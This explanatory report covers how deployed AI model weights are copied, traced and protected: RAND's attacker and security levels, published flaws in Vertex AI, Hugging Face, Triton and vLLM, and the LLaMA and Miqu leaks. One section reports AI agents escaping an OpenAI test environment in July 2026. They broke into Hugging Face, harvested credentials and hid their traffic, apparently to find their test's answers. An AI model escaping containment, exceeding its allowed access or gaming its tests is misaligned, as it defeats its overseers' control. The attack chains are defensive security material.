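# Unauthorised Copying of Deployed AI Systems: How Copies Are Made, Traced and Contained

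## What a deployed AI system consists of and what counts as a copy

Unauthorised copying of an AI system means duplicating the files or memory contents that make the system work, without permission from the company that owns it. The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding agents. A developer trains such a model once, at great expense, and then runs it on servers. Customers send text to the model and get text back through an application programming interface (API), but never receive the model itself. To produce answers, the model has to be in readable form on some machine, and anyone who controls that machine can usually copy it.

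Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. It is based largely on interviews with 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report concentrates on the weights and leaves aside the several other parts of a deployed system. People who say that somebody "copied a model" do not always mean the same parts.

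### The parts of a running system

The weights are the numbers a model learned in training. In a language model, they are arranged in large tables (matrices). The model produces each token, a word or part of one, by running the text so far through calculations that use these tables. The weights normally stay fixed while the model serves customers, so conversations are not stored in them.

To run a file of weights, a server also needs the architecture, which is the plan of the calculations; the tokenizer, a fixed vocabulary that turns text into numbers and back; and the serving code, which loads everything onto the hardware, queues the requests and returns the answers. RAND named only two things that a thief still lacks after taking the weights: the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. It added that a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.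 Serving code is hardly an obstacle, because free serving programs exist for many common designs and a competent engineer can adapt one. The adapted program may be slower than the original service, but the answers come from the same model.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights, added by fine-tuning (a further, shorter round of training), that customises a larger model for one customer or task. In the common "low-rank" kind, the developer leaves the model's original tables of weights unchanged and trains two thin tables to modify each one. For example, a table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million weights. The thin tables, one of 8,192 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,192, hold 262,144 weights between them, 1/256 as many. Their product has the same shape as the original table, and the server adds the two together. Because an adapter records only a difference from the base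 model, it is useless without that model, but the base model still runs without the adapter and lacks only the customisation.

The system prompt is text that the operator puts before every conversation to set the assistant's name, tone, tools and limits. A copy of the weights does not include it, so the copy will seem like a different product, but a thief who cares about the resemblance can write a new prompt in an afternoon. Many platforms also run separate filters that screen requests and answers. These are not part of the weights either, so a copied model starts with fewer restrictions than the original.

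The remaining component is the running state, which is everything the system holds beyond its weights while it works. Part of it is cached computation, the intermediate results that the server keeps so that it does not have to process the same text again. Anyone with the weights and the text can recompute these. Conversation memory and an agent's stored notes and files cannot be recomputed, because they record things that happened. If a coding agent has spent three weeks inside a company's software, a copy of its weights alone will be equally able but will have none of the information the agent gathered about that software. Copying only the notes is an ordinary data breach, since it exposes the company's secrets but not the model.

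A working copy needs the weights, the architecture, the tokenizer and some serving code. The adapter, the system prompt and the running state only make it resemble a particular deployment, although an adapter sometimes provides the skill that customers were paying for.

### How large the weights are

The size of a weight file follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

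A parameter is one learned number, so for this purpose parameters and weights are the same thing. For a model of one trillion parameters:

| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| 8 bits | 1 | 1 terabyte |
| 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 terabytes (500 gigabytes) |

The lower rows come from quantisation, which means rounding each number to fewer bits. Operators do it to save memory, usually with some loss of quality, and a thief can do it to make the stolen copy smaller. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger than the table shows, because most formats also store a scaling factor for each small block of numbers. One 16-bit factor for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to about 560 gigabytes.

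Some models now have well over a trillion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Its weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits, 2.8 at 8 bits and 1.4 at 4 bits. At the ratio worked out above, an adapter for a trillion-parameter model would take up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits, which fits on a phone. The size of a system prompt is measured in kilobytes.

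A model's large size is one of the defender's few advantages. RAND assumed that frontier models, the most capable of their time, would occupy terabytes and keep growing, and that this makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. The architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take elsewhere. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended this point to training know-how in general. Such know-how is spread across code, documents and people and can leak in a conversation, whereas weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep in one place and guard. The two overlap a little, because anyone who holds the weights can infer some of the developer's technical innovations from them.

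### Where the weights can be read

Training produces a set of files, which the developer uploads to cloud storage or to a model registry, a catalogue that tracks versions and supplies the right one to each server. The files then go to the inference servers, which hold the weights in memory and produce the model's answers. Some platforms pack the weights into a container image, a bundle of a program and everything it needs to start. Others ship a small image that fetches the weights at start-up. Every place that stores an image with the weights inside holds a full copy of the model.

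The server reads the files from disk into its main memory, and from there into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A terabyte of weights does not fit on one current chip, so the serving code splits the model across several. Encryption can protect the weights on disk and on the network, but it normally ends at the accelerator, because an ordinary chip needs unencrypted numbers to calculate with. Confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated even in use, is the main attempt to protect the weights there.

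Someone with the right access can therefore read complete weights in:

- the storage bucket or registry, and any backups of it;
- container images that include the weights, and cached copies of those images;
- the disks of inference servers;
- main memory during loading, and accelerator memory for as long as the service runs;
- machines away from the serving path, such as training clusters, research servers and customers' own hardware.

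RAND considered five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public API, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. Each environment can add more copies. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers will probably move them back into datacentres.

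The answers users receive contain no weights, but the weights determine every word of them. Some APIs also return the probability of each token, which gives an outsider more information. With enough answers, a customer can in principle infer some of the weights. Security researchers call this model extraction, and publicly known methods recover a fragment of a large model at best.

Very few people need to read the weights. The serving program has to, but almost everyone else only wants answers or the results of an experiment. RAND gives this as a reason for optimism: most uses do not require flexible read access, so a company can have its staff work with the model through interfaces that do not let them copy it.

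### Four things that people call copying

An exact copy is a duplicate of the model's weights. Given the same input and settings, it behaves like the original, apart from the randomness that most systems add when they choose words. If someone steals the weights and rounds them to 4 bits or fine-tunes them, the numbers change, but the new weights are still derived from the stolen file. This matters when an owner tries to prove where a suspect model came from.

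A partial copy contains only some of the weights, such as an adapter without its base model, a fragment obtained by extraction, or five of the eight files from an interrupted download. A language model uses all its layers to produce each answer, so a copy with a large gap is usually useless until the thief retrains the missing part. It can still reveal design details.

An imitation model is a different model trained on the original's outputs. This technique is called distillation, and the new model is the "student" that learns from a "teacher". Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, counts this use as authorised, along with the distillation of open models under permissive licences. According to the brief, an authorised distiller can train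 the student on the teacher's internal activations or full probabilities, while an outsider can use only what the API returns. Either way, the student has its own weights and often its own architecture. It tends to be good at what the distiller asked about, but there is no reason to expect it to match the teacher elsewhere.

In the prominent cases of 2026, American developers accused Chinese ones of imitating their models, and none of the complaints includes a claim that anyone took weights. In February, Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused MiniMax (more than 13 million exchanges), Moonshot AI (more than 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (more than 150,000) of drawing over 16 million exchanges in total from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI followed at the end of September with a complaint about Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026)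 reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. According to Business Today, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, from more than 4,000 users, that used one prompting technique to expose the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI said that nobody had hacked its systems or breached a database, and it tied a core group of the users to Moonshot but was not sure that they all belonged together. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July, more than a week before that peak, so the traffic cannot have shaped the model as first shown. The White House made a related charge, that Moonshot built Kimi K3 with help from Anthropic's Fable model, which Moonshot had not publicly answered when Hamit (2026) wrote *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* on 23 July. China rejected that charge and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according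 to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026), and researchers cited by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed to a lack of evidence.

Unauthorised use alone does not copy the model. Someone with a stolen password or API key runs the model on the owner's servers, at the owner's or another customer's expense, and loses access when the owner cancels the password or key. Such use can still do harm, and it can supply the answers for an imitation model, as the fraudulent accounts allegedly did.

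### Why a copy is unlike a stolen object

When someone copies a company's model weights, the company still has every file and its service runs as before. The only evidence is indirect, such as an odd entry in an access log or more outgoing traffic than usual, and the company will find it only if someone was recording these things and checks the records. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them.

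The owner also cannot take the copy back. Cancelling passwords and fixing the vulnerability prevents further theft but does not affect the copy already taken. A weight file can be run without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot disable it by switching off a licence server or withholding updates. The holder can duplicate the file again in minutes or hours, so returning a disk does not prove that no other copies exist. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked, and it described the leaks as irreversible. It argued that securing particular copies of weights has no value once the weights are public.

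The owner does lose exclusivity, which is most of what the training money bought. For models from 2023, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens. This difference matters because a thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, on hardware that is expensive but obtainable.

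### RAND's map of attacks, attackers and security levels

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, meaning individual techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code;
- compromising existing credentials;
- undermining the access control system;
- bypassing that system altogether, for instance through a forgotten and less secure copy;
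- attacks specific to AI;
- difficult access to data or networks, such as wiretaps;
- physical access;
- supply chain attacks;
- human intelligence, which covers bribes, extortion and planted employees.

The AI-specific group includes both extraction and distillation. RAND covered "theft, copying, or mimicry", which is broader than copying as the term is used above, because someone who distils a model never has the original model's weights.

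It then defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level is meant to withstand the attacker class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the attacker definitions in full. The budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers | People, time and budget | One measure that the level adds |
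|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Access control and an access log |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money and real access | Staff work with weights only through copy-resistant software |
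| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on output rate; confidential computing |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus decades of state infrastructure | Weights outside production on a completely isolated network |

The higher levels are worded more cautiously. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some held that SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also shared considerable uncertainty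 about how feasible the AI-specific attacks are. The scale is best read as organised expert judgement. It is not based on measured break-in rates, and RAND said that it is not a compliance standard.

It still helps show where a given defence stops working. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company can be well protected against criminals and have no defence against an intelligence service. Strength in one category also doesn't make up for weakness in another, because the vectors are often independent routes to the same file. A company with excellent guards and encrypted disks can still lose its model if a second copy sits in a badly configured storage bucket.

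## How flaws in hosting platforms expose models, and what the patches change

A badly configured storage bucket is normally the owner's mistake, but many companies run their models on somebody else's platform, where a flaw they did not make and cannot see may expose the files. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face all rent out such platforms. Hugging Face also runs one of the most popular public libraries of AI models and datasets. Most of what outsiders know about these flaws comes from security researchers who broke in to test the platforms and reported what they found. In July 2026, an intruder with no arrangement to test the platform also got into Hugging Face.

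### How a platform keeps its tenants apart

A platform runs the workloads of many tenants (its customers) on shared machines. Workloads usually run in containers. A container is a program that starts from a container image and has its own view of files and the network. Containers on one machine share the core of the operating system, so a flaw or a loose setting there can let a program reach other containers. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including the operating system. It provides stronger isolation than a container but uses more memory and runs more slowly. Many platforms use a program called Kubernetes to spread containers over a group of machines, known as a cluster, and to enforce rules about what each container may do.

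Separately, each piece of the platform's software runs under a service identity, an account with its own permissions. When a program tries to read a file of weights, the storage service checks the identity's permissions, not who wrote the program. Programs often get the credentials for their identity from the cloud's metadata service, a local address that any software on the machine can query unless the operator blocks access. Someone who can run code in a container can therefore often take on the identity of that container or the machine it runs on.

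Model hosting strains both layers. A model package often includes code, such as Python files that define an unusual architecture or, on some platforms, a complete container image. The weight file can carry code too, because developers have long saved models in pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. Rapid7, a security company, described pickle model files on Hugging Face that install remote access trojans, which give an outsider control of the machine. A platform that loads a customer's model may therefore be running a stranger's program close to other customers' weights.

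The software that deploys models has to fetch images, read weights and write logs for every model in a customer's account. Its permissions tend to be too broad because the easiest arrangement is to give it one identity that can read every model's files. This is harmless unless one of the models is malicious and can use that identity to read the others.

### From one deployed model to all the others

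Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in November 2024 how much such an identity can access. Its paper *ModeLeak* describes two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. A Vertex customer keeps data and trained models in a project, the basic unit of permissions on Google's cloud. Google runs the customer's training jobs and deployed models in separate "tenant projects" attached to the customer's project.

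One flaw involved custom jobs, in which customers run their own code to train or tune a model. The code ran under one of Google's service identities, which could list every service account in the customer's project, read and write every storage bucket, and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. An employee whose only permission was to start custom jobs could therefore reach all of the project's data, including any model weights in its buckets. Unit 42 also downloaded container images from Google's internal repositories, which its original account could not access, but it could not tell how much the images exposed.

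The other flaw led directly to models. Four boundaries failed in turn:

1. Vertex AI accepted a model whose container image Unit 42 had altered, and ran the added code. Nothing stopped that code from opening a connection to the researchers' own machine.
2. The code acted under the service identity for online prediction, which could see far more than the one deployment it was serving. Google had linked this identity to permissions inside the Kubernetes clusters, so the same credentials worked there too.
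3. The identity could read the container images of every deployed model in the project, including deployments that other teams had made, and Unit 42 downloaded them.
4. It could also copy the storage buckets that held the deployed models. For fine-tuned language models, Google's web console greyed out the export button, but the adapters lay in these buckets as ordinary files.

The prediction identity could change almost nothing. Unit 42 tried to create, alter and delete things in the clusters and failed each time. But a thief needs only read access to copy weights, so a read-only account, which administrators often regard as the safe choice, protects against sabotage but not against this kind of theft. The greyed-out button had a similar weakness, because it restricted people using the console but left the files open to any program with the right identity.

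Unit 42 took exact copies of the smaller conventional machine-learning models. From the language models it took adapters, and it did not claim to have taken the base models. Since an adapter needs its base model to work, a thief could rebuild a customised version only if the base is an open model that anyone can download. Unit 42 also warned that adapters can expose sensitive information from the fine-tuning data, but it did not extract any in the test.

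Unit 42 did all this in a project it had set up for the purpose. The researchers did not reach another Google customer's models, and they named no real victim. But in a large company, one project may hold the work of several teams, and then anyone who can deploy a model can copy every team's models. An honest employee could also trigger the copying by accident. In Unit 42's scenario, a data scientist deploys a useful model from a public library, and code inside it copies the project's other models.

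Google fixed both flaws. Unit 42 does not describe the changes, but the attack chain suggests narrower permissions as the remedy, with each deployment given an identity that can read only one image and one set of weights. If Google's platform had worked that way, the hostile model could have read only its own files. Unit 42 advised customers to let very few people deploy models into a project that contains sensitive ones, to keep test and production environments apart, and to check every model before deploying it.

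### Shared inference and shared builds

A hostile model that can reach other customers is a more serious problem. Wiz, a cloud security company, investigated whether this was possible at Hugging Face in 2024. Hugging Face let any user upload a model and test it on the company's inference servers. The company scanned pickle files and put warnings on dangerous ones, but still ran them when a user sent a request. Wiz uploaded a pickle model containing code, and the servers ran the code.

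The model's container could query the metadata service of the machine it ran on, which let Wiz obtain that machine's identity in the Kubernetes cluster. Wiz calls this access a fairly common misconfiguration, or insecure default, on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. With that identity, the researchers could read secrets in the cluster (passwords and keys that programs use to contact each other) and move further into it.

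Wiz's accounts differ on how far the researchers got. In its long article, Wiz says they "could gain" access to other customers' models. In a short entry in its database of cloud incidents, it says they did gain access to other customers' models, applications and datasets. Neither account describes the download of a particular customer's private model. The safest reading is that the isolation between customers had failed and that Wiz stopped once it had shown this.

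Wiz found a different weakness in Spaces, the service on which Hugging Face's users host small applications. Running applications were quite well isolated, but the process that built them was not, even though it also ran customers' code. The build machine could connect to an internal registry that held other customers' container images, and Wiz could download and overwrite all of them. An attacker could have copied a model from any image that contained its weights and inserted code into other customers' applications.

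Wiz recommended configuring the inference service so that its containers can't reach the metadata service, and requiring authentication for the registry even on the internal network. Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit, and that it had also needed to segment the areas where models run to limit what a hostile model can reach. It promoted safetensors, a file format that stores the weights as plain numbers with a short description of their layout, so it contains no executable code. The security firm Trail of Bits had audited the format.

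Hugging Face considered banning pickle and considered doing nothing, but settled on scanning and warnings because so many developers still used the format, often for low-risk tests. That choice is defensible for a public library if isolation holds when a scan misses something, but it means the platform still runs strangers' code by design.

### Models that arrive under a trusted name

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and title, and when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the name. A newcomer can then upload a hostile model under the old title, and every program that fetches the model by name gets the new one. Unit 42 called this Model Namespace Reuse. A company that tells its staff to deploy models only from trusted authors is therefore protected only if each name still belongs to the same author.

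Transferred models are more dangerous than deleted ones, which produce an error until someone takes over their names. When an author transfers a model to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users have no reason to update their code. If the old account then disappears and a stranger registers its name, the redirection ends and users receive the stranger's model without noticing an interruption.

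Unit 42 tested this on two large platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models for direct deployment, including some whose authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one such account name from each platform's list, uploaded a model with code in it, and got access to the environment where the platform ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects, including several well-known ones, that referred to models under names anyone could claim.

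On Vertex AI, Unit 42 described the environment it reached as a dedicated container with limited scope. It did not report reading other models from there, which is consistent with Google having fixed the earlier flaw. But the researchers removed their code once they had shown that it ran, and they do not say that they looked for other models, so the test provides little evidence of how well the fix works. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the deployed endpoint, which they called an initial foothold in the customer's environment.

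Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. The weakness remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone. The main remedy is to pin a version, which means requesting a particular revision by its identifier. Git, the system in which Hugging Face stores models, computes that identifier from the content, so a stranger's replacement has a different one and the request fails. For sensitive work, Unit 42 recommended copying a checked version into the company's own storage and loading it from there.

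Users can also verify who made a model if its author signs each revision with a private key, and Hugging Face advises users to look for such signatures. A stranger who registers an abandoned name does not have the old author's key, so cannot sign as that author. A signature proves only where a model came from, so a signed model can still be harmful.

### Flaws in the inference server

Malicious code inside a model is of limited use to a thief if the server runs only that model. The only weights there are the thief's own, so the thief needs a further weakness, such as a service identity with broad permissions, to reach anything of value. A flaw that outsiders can trigger with a request carries a greater risk of theft, because the server they attack already has somebody's valuable model in memory.

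Triton, NVIDIA's widely used inference server, had a flaw of this sort in 2025. According to Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, an error message revealed the name of a private area of memory that the server needed for its own work, and a feature that lets customers share memory with the server did not check whether the area they named was theirs. Together, these mistakes let an outsider without a login read and write to the private area, which Wiz judged could lead to complete control of the server. Wiz listed model theft as a possible result but did not demonstrate it, and withheld the details of the last step of the attack. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

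The other recurring weakness concerns vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Its operators can set whether the server may run Python code that comes with a model, and a cautious operator turns this off. The setting has failed repeatedly:

- OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records a bypass in the part of vLLM that loads model configurations. The operator had to do nothing more than load the hostile model.
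- OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) covers a flaw from January 2026, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. vLLM loaded code from the model's repository without consulting the setting. According to the Nixpkgs Security Tracker, this happened at start-up, before the server handled any request, and version 0.14.0 fixed it.
- NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, in the American government's database of flaws, reports that two model files in vLLM had the permission switched on permanently, whatever the operator chose. Version 0.18.0 fixed this. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, which seems to describe the same defect, names the affected models as NemotronVL and KimiK25 and warns that two Red Hat products inherited it.

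NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) records a related flaw that did not involve the setting. Before version 0.22.0, vLLM relied on an assertion, a check that programmers mainly use for debugging, to keep hostile models from running code. Safetensors would not have helped in these cases if the code sat elsewhere in the package, because a safe format for the weights protects only the weights file. The configuration and Python modules need their own protection.

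vLLM has also had a flaw that worked through requests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* describes unsafe handling of data that users could send to an affected interface. Any user with access to it could crash the server and potentially run code on it, until version 0.11.1. For an operator whose model is the thing worth stealing, this is closer to the Triton case than to the hostile packages.

The practical defence is to assume that the inference server will have another such flaw. An operator can run each valuable model in its own environment, give the server an identity that can read only that model, and block connections from the server to the internet. These measures make it harder for an intruder to reach other models or send the weights out, but they don't stop an intruder in the serving program from reading the weights it has loaded. Confidential computing tries to address that problem.

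A server that blocks all outgoing connections can still leak data, because it must return answers. In the 2024 Hugging Face test, Wiz altered its hostile model to return the results of commands as ordinary replies.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

The cases above were demonstrations, but in July 2026 an intruder crossed a similar series of boundaries on a working platform, Hugging Face. The intruder was a system of AI agents that had escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face did not know this when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It published a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI contributed to it, according to Fortune (2026).

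The agents got in through a dataset, because two checks failed in Hugging Face's automatic processing of uploaded datasets. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the Italian firm noze's summary of the longer report, explains that the platform restricted which remote addresses a dataset could point to but did not restrict local files, so a dataset could expose the secrets of the worker processing it. A template in a dataset's configuration could also run as code. From the worker, the agents collected credentials from the metadata service and the cluster. One shared credential had administrator rights over several internal clusters because it had been misconfigured.

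The metadata service had been the weak point in 2024 as well. Hugging Face fixed the issues that Wiz found in the inference service, but noze reports that the company blocked containers' access to the metadata service across the cluster only after the 2026 intrusion. The earlier fix probably covered the part of the platform that Wiz had tested but not the machines that process datasets, in which case anyone who had read Wiz's article would have known to try the metadata service on those machines.

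According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the tests OpenAI was running. The only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. By this account, they took no customer's private model. Hugging Face also found no tampering with public models and verified that its published packages and container images were clean.

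The company believed that the agents were looking for the solutions to their own test. The agents' administrator rights on several clusters probably gave them access to much more than five datasets. Private models may have stayed untouched mainly because the agents were looking for something else, and an intruder who wanted weights might have taken them.

The attack took days to detect. The agents' first action came early on 9 July and their last on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July. In its first disclosure, the company credited the detection to an AI-assisted system that sorts security alerts and found a pattern across several of them. But according to noze's summary of the longer report, several layers of monitoring had raised signals during the attack, and nobody had connected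 them or raised their priority in time.

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised, and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may start in its clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. Where direct connections to the internet were blocked, the agents had relayed their traffic through an application that a user had hosted on Hugging Face itself.

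### What a patch leaves open

A patch restores a boundary from the day someone installs it. On a managed platform such as Vertex AI, the provider can repair its own service for every customer at once. Each operator of a program like Triton or vLLM has to install upgrades themselves, and keep doing so. A year after the Triton fix, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told operators in *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) that older versions of Triton were vulnerable again.

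Servers are exposed long before a patch is released. Wiz told NVIDIA about the Triton flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the corrected version 81 days later, on 4 August. Somebody else reported a very similar leak through an error message on 3 June, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). Two groups of researchers thus reported much the same weakness within three weeks, and nobody can count the people who find such flaws and tell no one. Once the patch is out, attackers can also learn from the advisory how servers that still lack it are vulnerable.

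The patch also does not remove an intruder who is already inside or cancel the passwords the intruder has collected, so Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials as well as correct the code. No patch can recover weights that have already been stolen. The owner of a model exposed by a flaw therefore wants to know whether anyone exploited the flaw, and the evidence is mostly in logs.

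A good access log records which identity read which file, when, and from what network address. In the Vertex AI case, such a log could have shown the prediction identity reading the models of unrelated deployments. But that identity routinely reads models in order to load them, and the storage service would have approved each request as valid. Somebody would have had to know which reads were abnormal. The reads also took place in projects that Google manages, so the customer's own log may not have included them.

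Storage logs can also be incomplete for simpler reasons. Cloud customers often have to turn on logging for reads, and many don't because it costs money and produces enormous files. Companies delete old logs, sometimes before anyone has discovered the flaw. Code running inside the inference server can read the weights from local memory or disk without sending a request to the storage service, so the storage log doesn't record it. If the thief used a valid password, as an insider would, the log shows only which account was used.

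Hugging Face's investigation shows how much even a well-equipped victim depends on luck. The agents had disguised their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding. For the timeline, it relied on the agents' own records, which few victims would be able to get. It had retrieved them from an outside server that the agents were using as a base.

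Records of network traffic are a useful second source because they show how much data moved, whichever identity was used. Hugging Face used them to rule out a bulk extraction of one internal database. A commentary, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no bulk transfer in the logs reviewed does not prove that nothing left. If the records are complete, the absence of a bulk transfer is fairly strong evidence that a terabyte of weights did not leave, but an adapter of a few gigabytes could pass as ordinary traffic on a busy platform.

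An owner who finds no trace of copying has to judge whether it happened from the length of the exposure and the quality of the records. It is sensible to assume that exposed passwords were stolen, because they are easy to replace. The same assumption about weights is much harder to act on, because replacing them means training a new model.

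## How insiders, contractors and early-access users copy or leak models

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to cross several boundaries before they could read anything of value. An engineer who works on a model already has an account, a laptop and the company's permission to read the weights. Contractors who test the model and early-access customers sometimes have the same permission. If any of these people copies the weights, the company has no flaw to patch, because every system worked as designed.

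### Why valid access is hard to police

A researcher starting an experiment finds the right checkpoint (a saved set of weights), copies it to a group of servers and perhaps makes a second copy for a colleague. A thief with the same account would begin the same way and leave the same entries in the storage log. The two cases differ only when the thief moves the copy somewhere the company has no use for it.

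Stealing confidential AI information can look like ordinary work, as a case at Google shows. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The 2024 indictment alleged that he pasted material from internal files into the notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Staff do each of these things every day, and he continued for about a year. He took documents rather than model weights. A terabyte of weights can't be pasted into a notes app, but an insider with the right permissions can move a large file with an equally ordinary command.

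Read access also tends to spread. The team that trained the model needs it first, then the engineers who prepare the model for the inference servers, then some of the people who test it for dangerous abilities. Administrators of the storage system may be able to give themselves access. An outside evaluator may need a copy, and so may a customer who wants to run the model on its own hardware. People change teams and keep their old permissions, because removing them can break a running job and leaving them in place causes no visible trouble until someone abuses them.

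A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each person with read access has the same small chance *p* of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others. With *n* such people, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance that any one reader leaks the model in a given year, is 0.1%, then the yearly chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 readers and about 63% with 1,000. Nobody knows the value of *p*, and it surely differs between a long-serving engineer and an early-access user who signed up through a form. But for small groups the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of readers, even if the company vets each one equally well.

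### Two models that early users leaked

The two best-known leaks of model weights date from 2023 and 2024, and anyone can now legally download much stronger models. The leaks are still useful to study because enough detail is public to trace each one from the first grant of access to the owner's response.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered the weights to researchers in universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who asked for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta said it would decide case by case. Approved applicants then downloaded the files. The models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, so at 16 bits per parameter the set took up about 236 gigabytes, small enough for a cheap portable drive.

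On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the complete set on 4chan, an anonymous forum. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there was no central server that Meta could ask someone to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

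Meta sent takedown requests to the sites it could reach. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights and published the wording of one request, quoted by Vice, in which Meta called the upload an unauthorised distribution of its property. After Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, GitHub acted against 403 repositories, including the original and users' copies of it. GitHub normally rejects files over 100 megabytes, so most of these probably held links or download scripts. Removing them made the weights a little harder to find, but the torrent remained available.

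A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta never publicly named the person who leaked the files. In July 2023 it released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use, which made control of the older weights much less important.

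Meta checked who applicants were only once, before granting access. It could refuse an applicant at that stage, but after approval only the licence restricted what recipients did with the files. Meta had no technical means of stopping them from sharing the files publicly or of limiting how they used them.

The second leak involved the French company Mistral. In late January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face under the name "miqu-1-70b", and a link soon appeared on 4chan. People who tried it noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and answered much like Mistral Medium, which the company sold only through its API. For a few days they argued about whether it was a real leak, an imitation model or a hoax.

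Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X on 31 January that an overenthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised copy of an old model, which carried a watermark (a hidden mark that can help an owner trace a copy). Mistral had built the model by further training Llama 2 so that it could start work quickly with a few selected customers, and by Mensch's account had distributed it "quite openly". The employee therefore had the weights and could publish them without a break-in.

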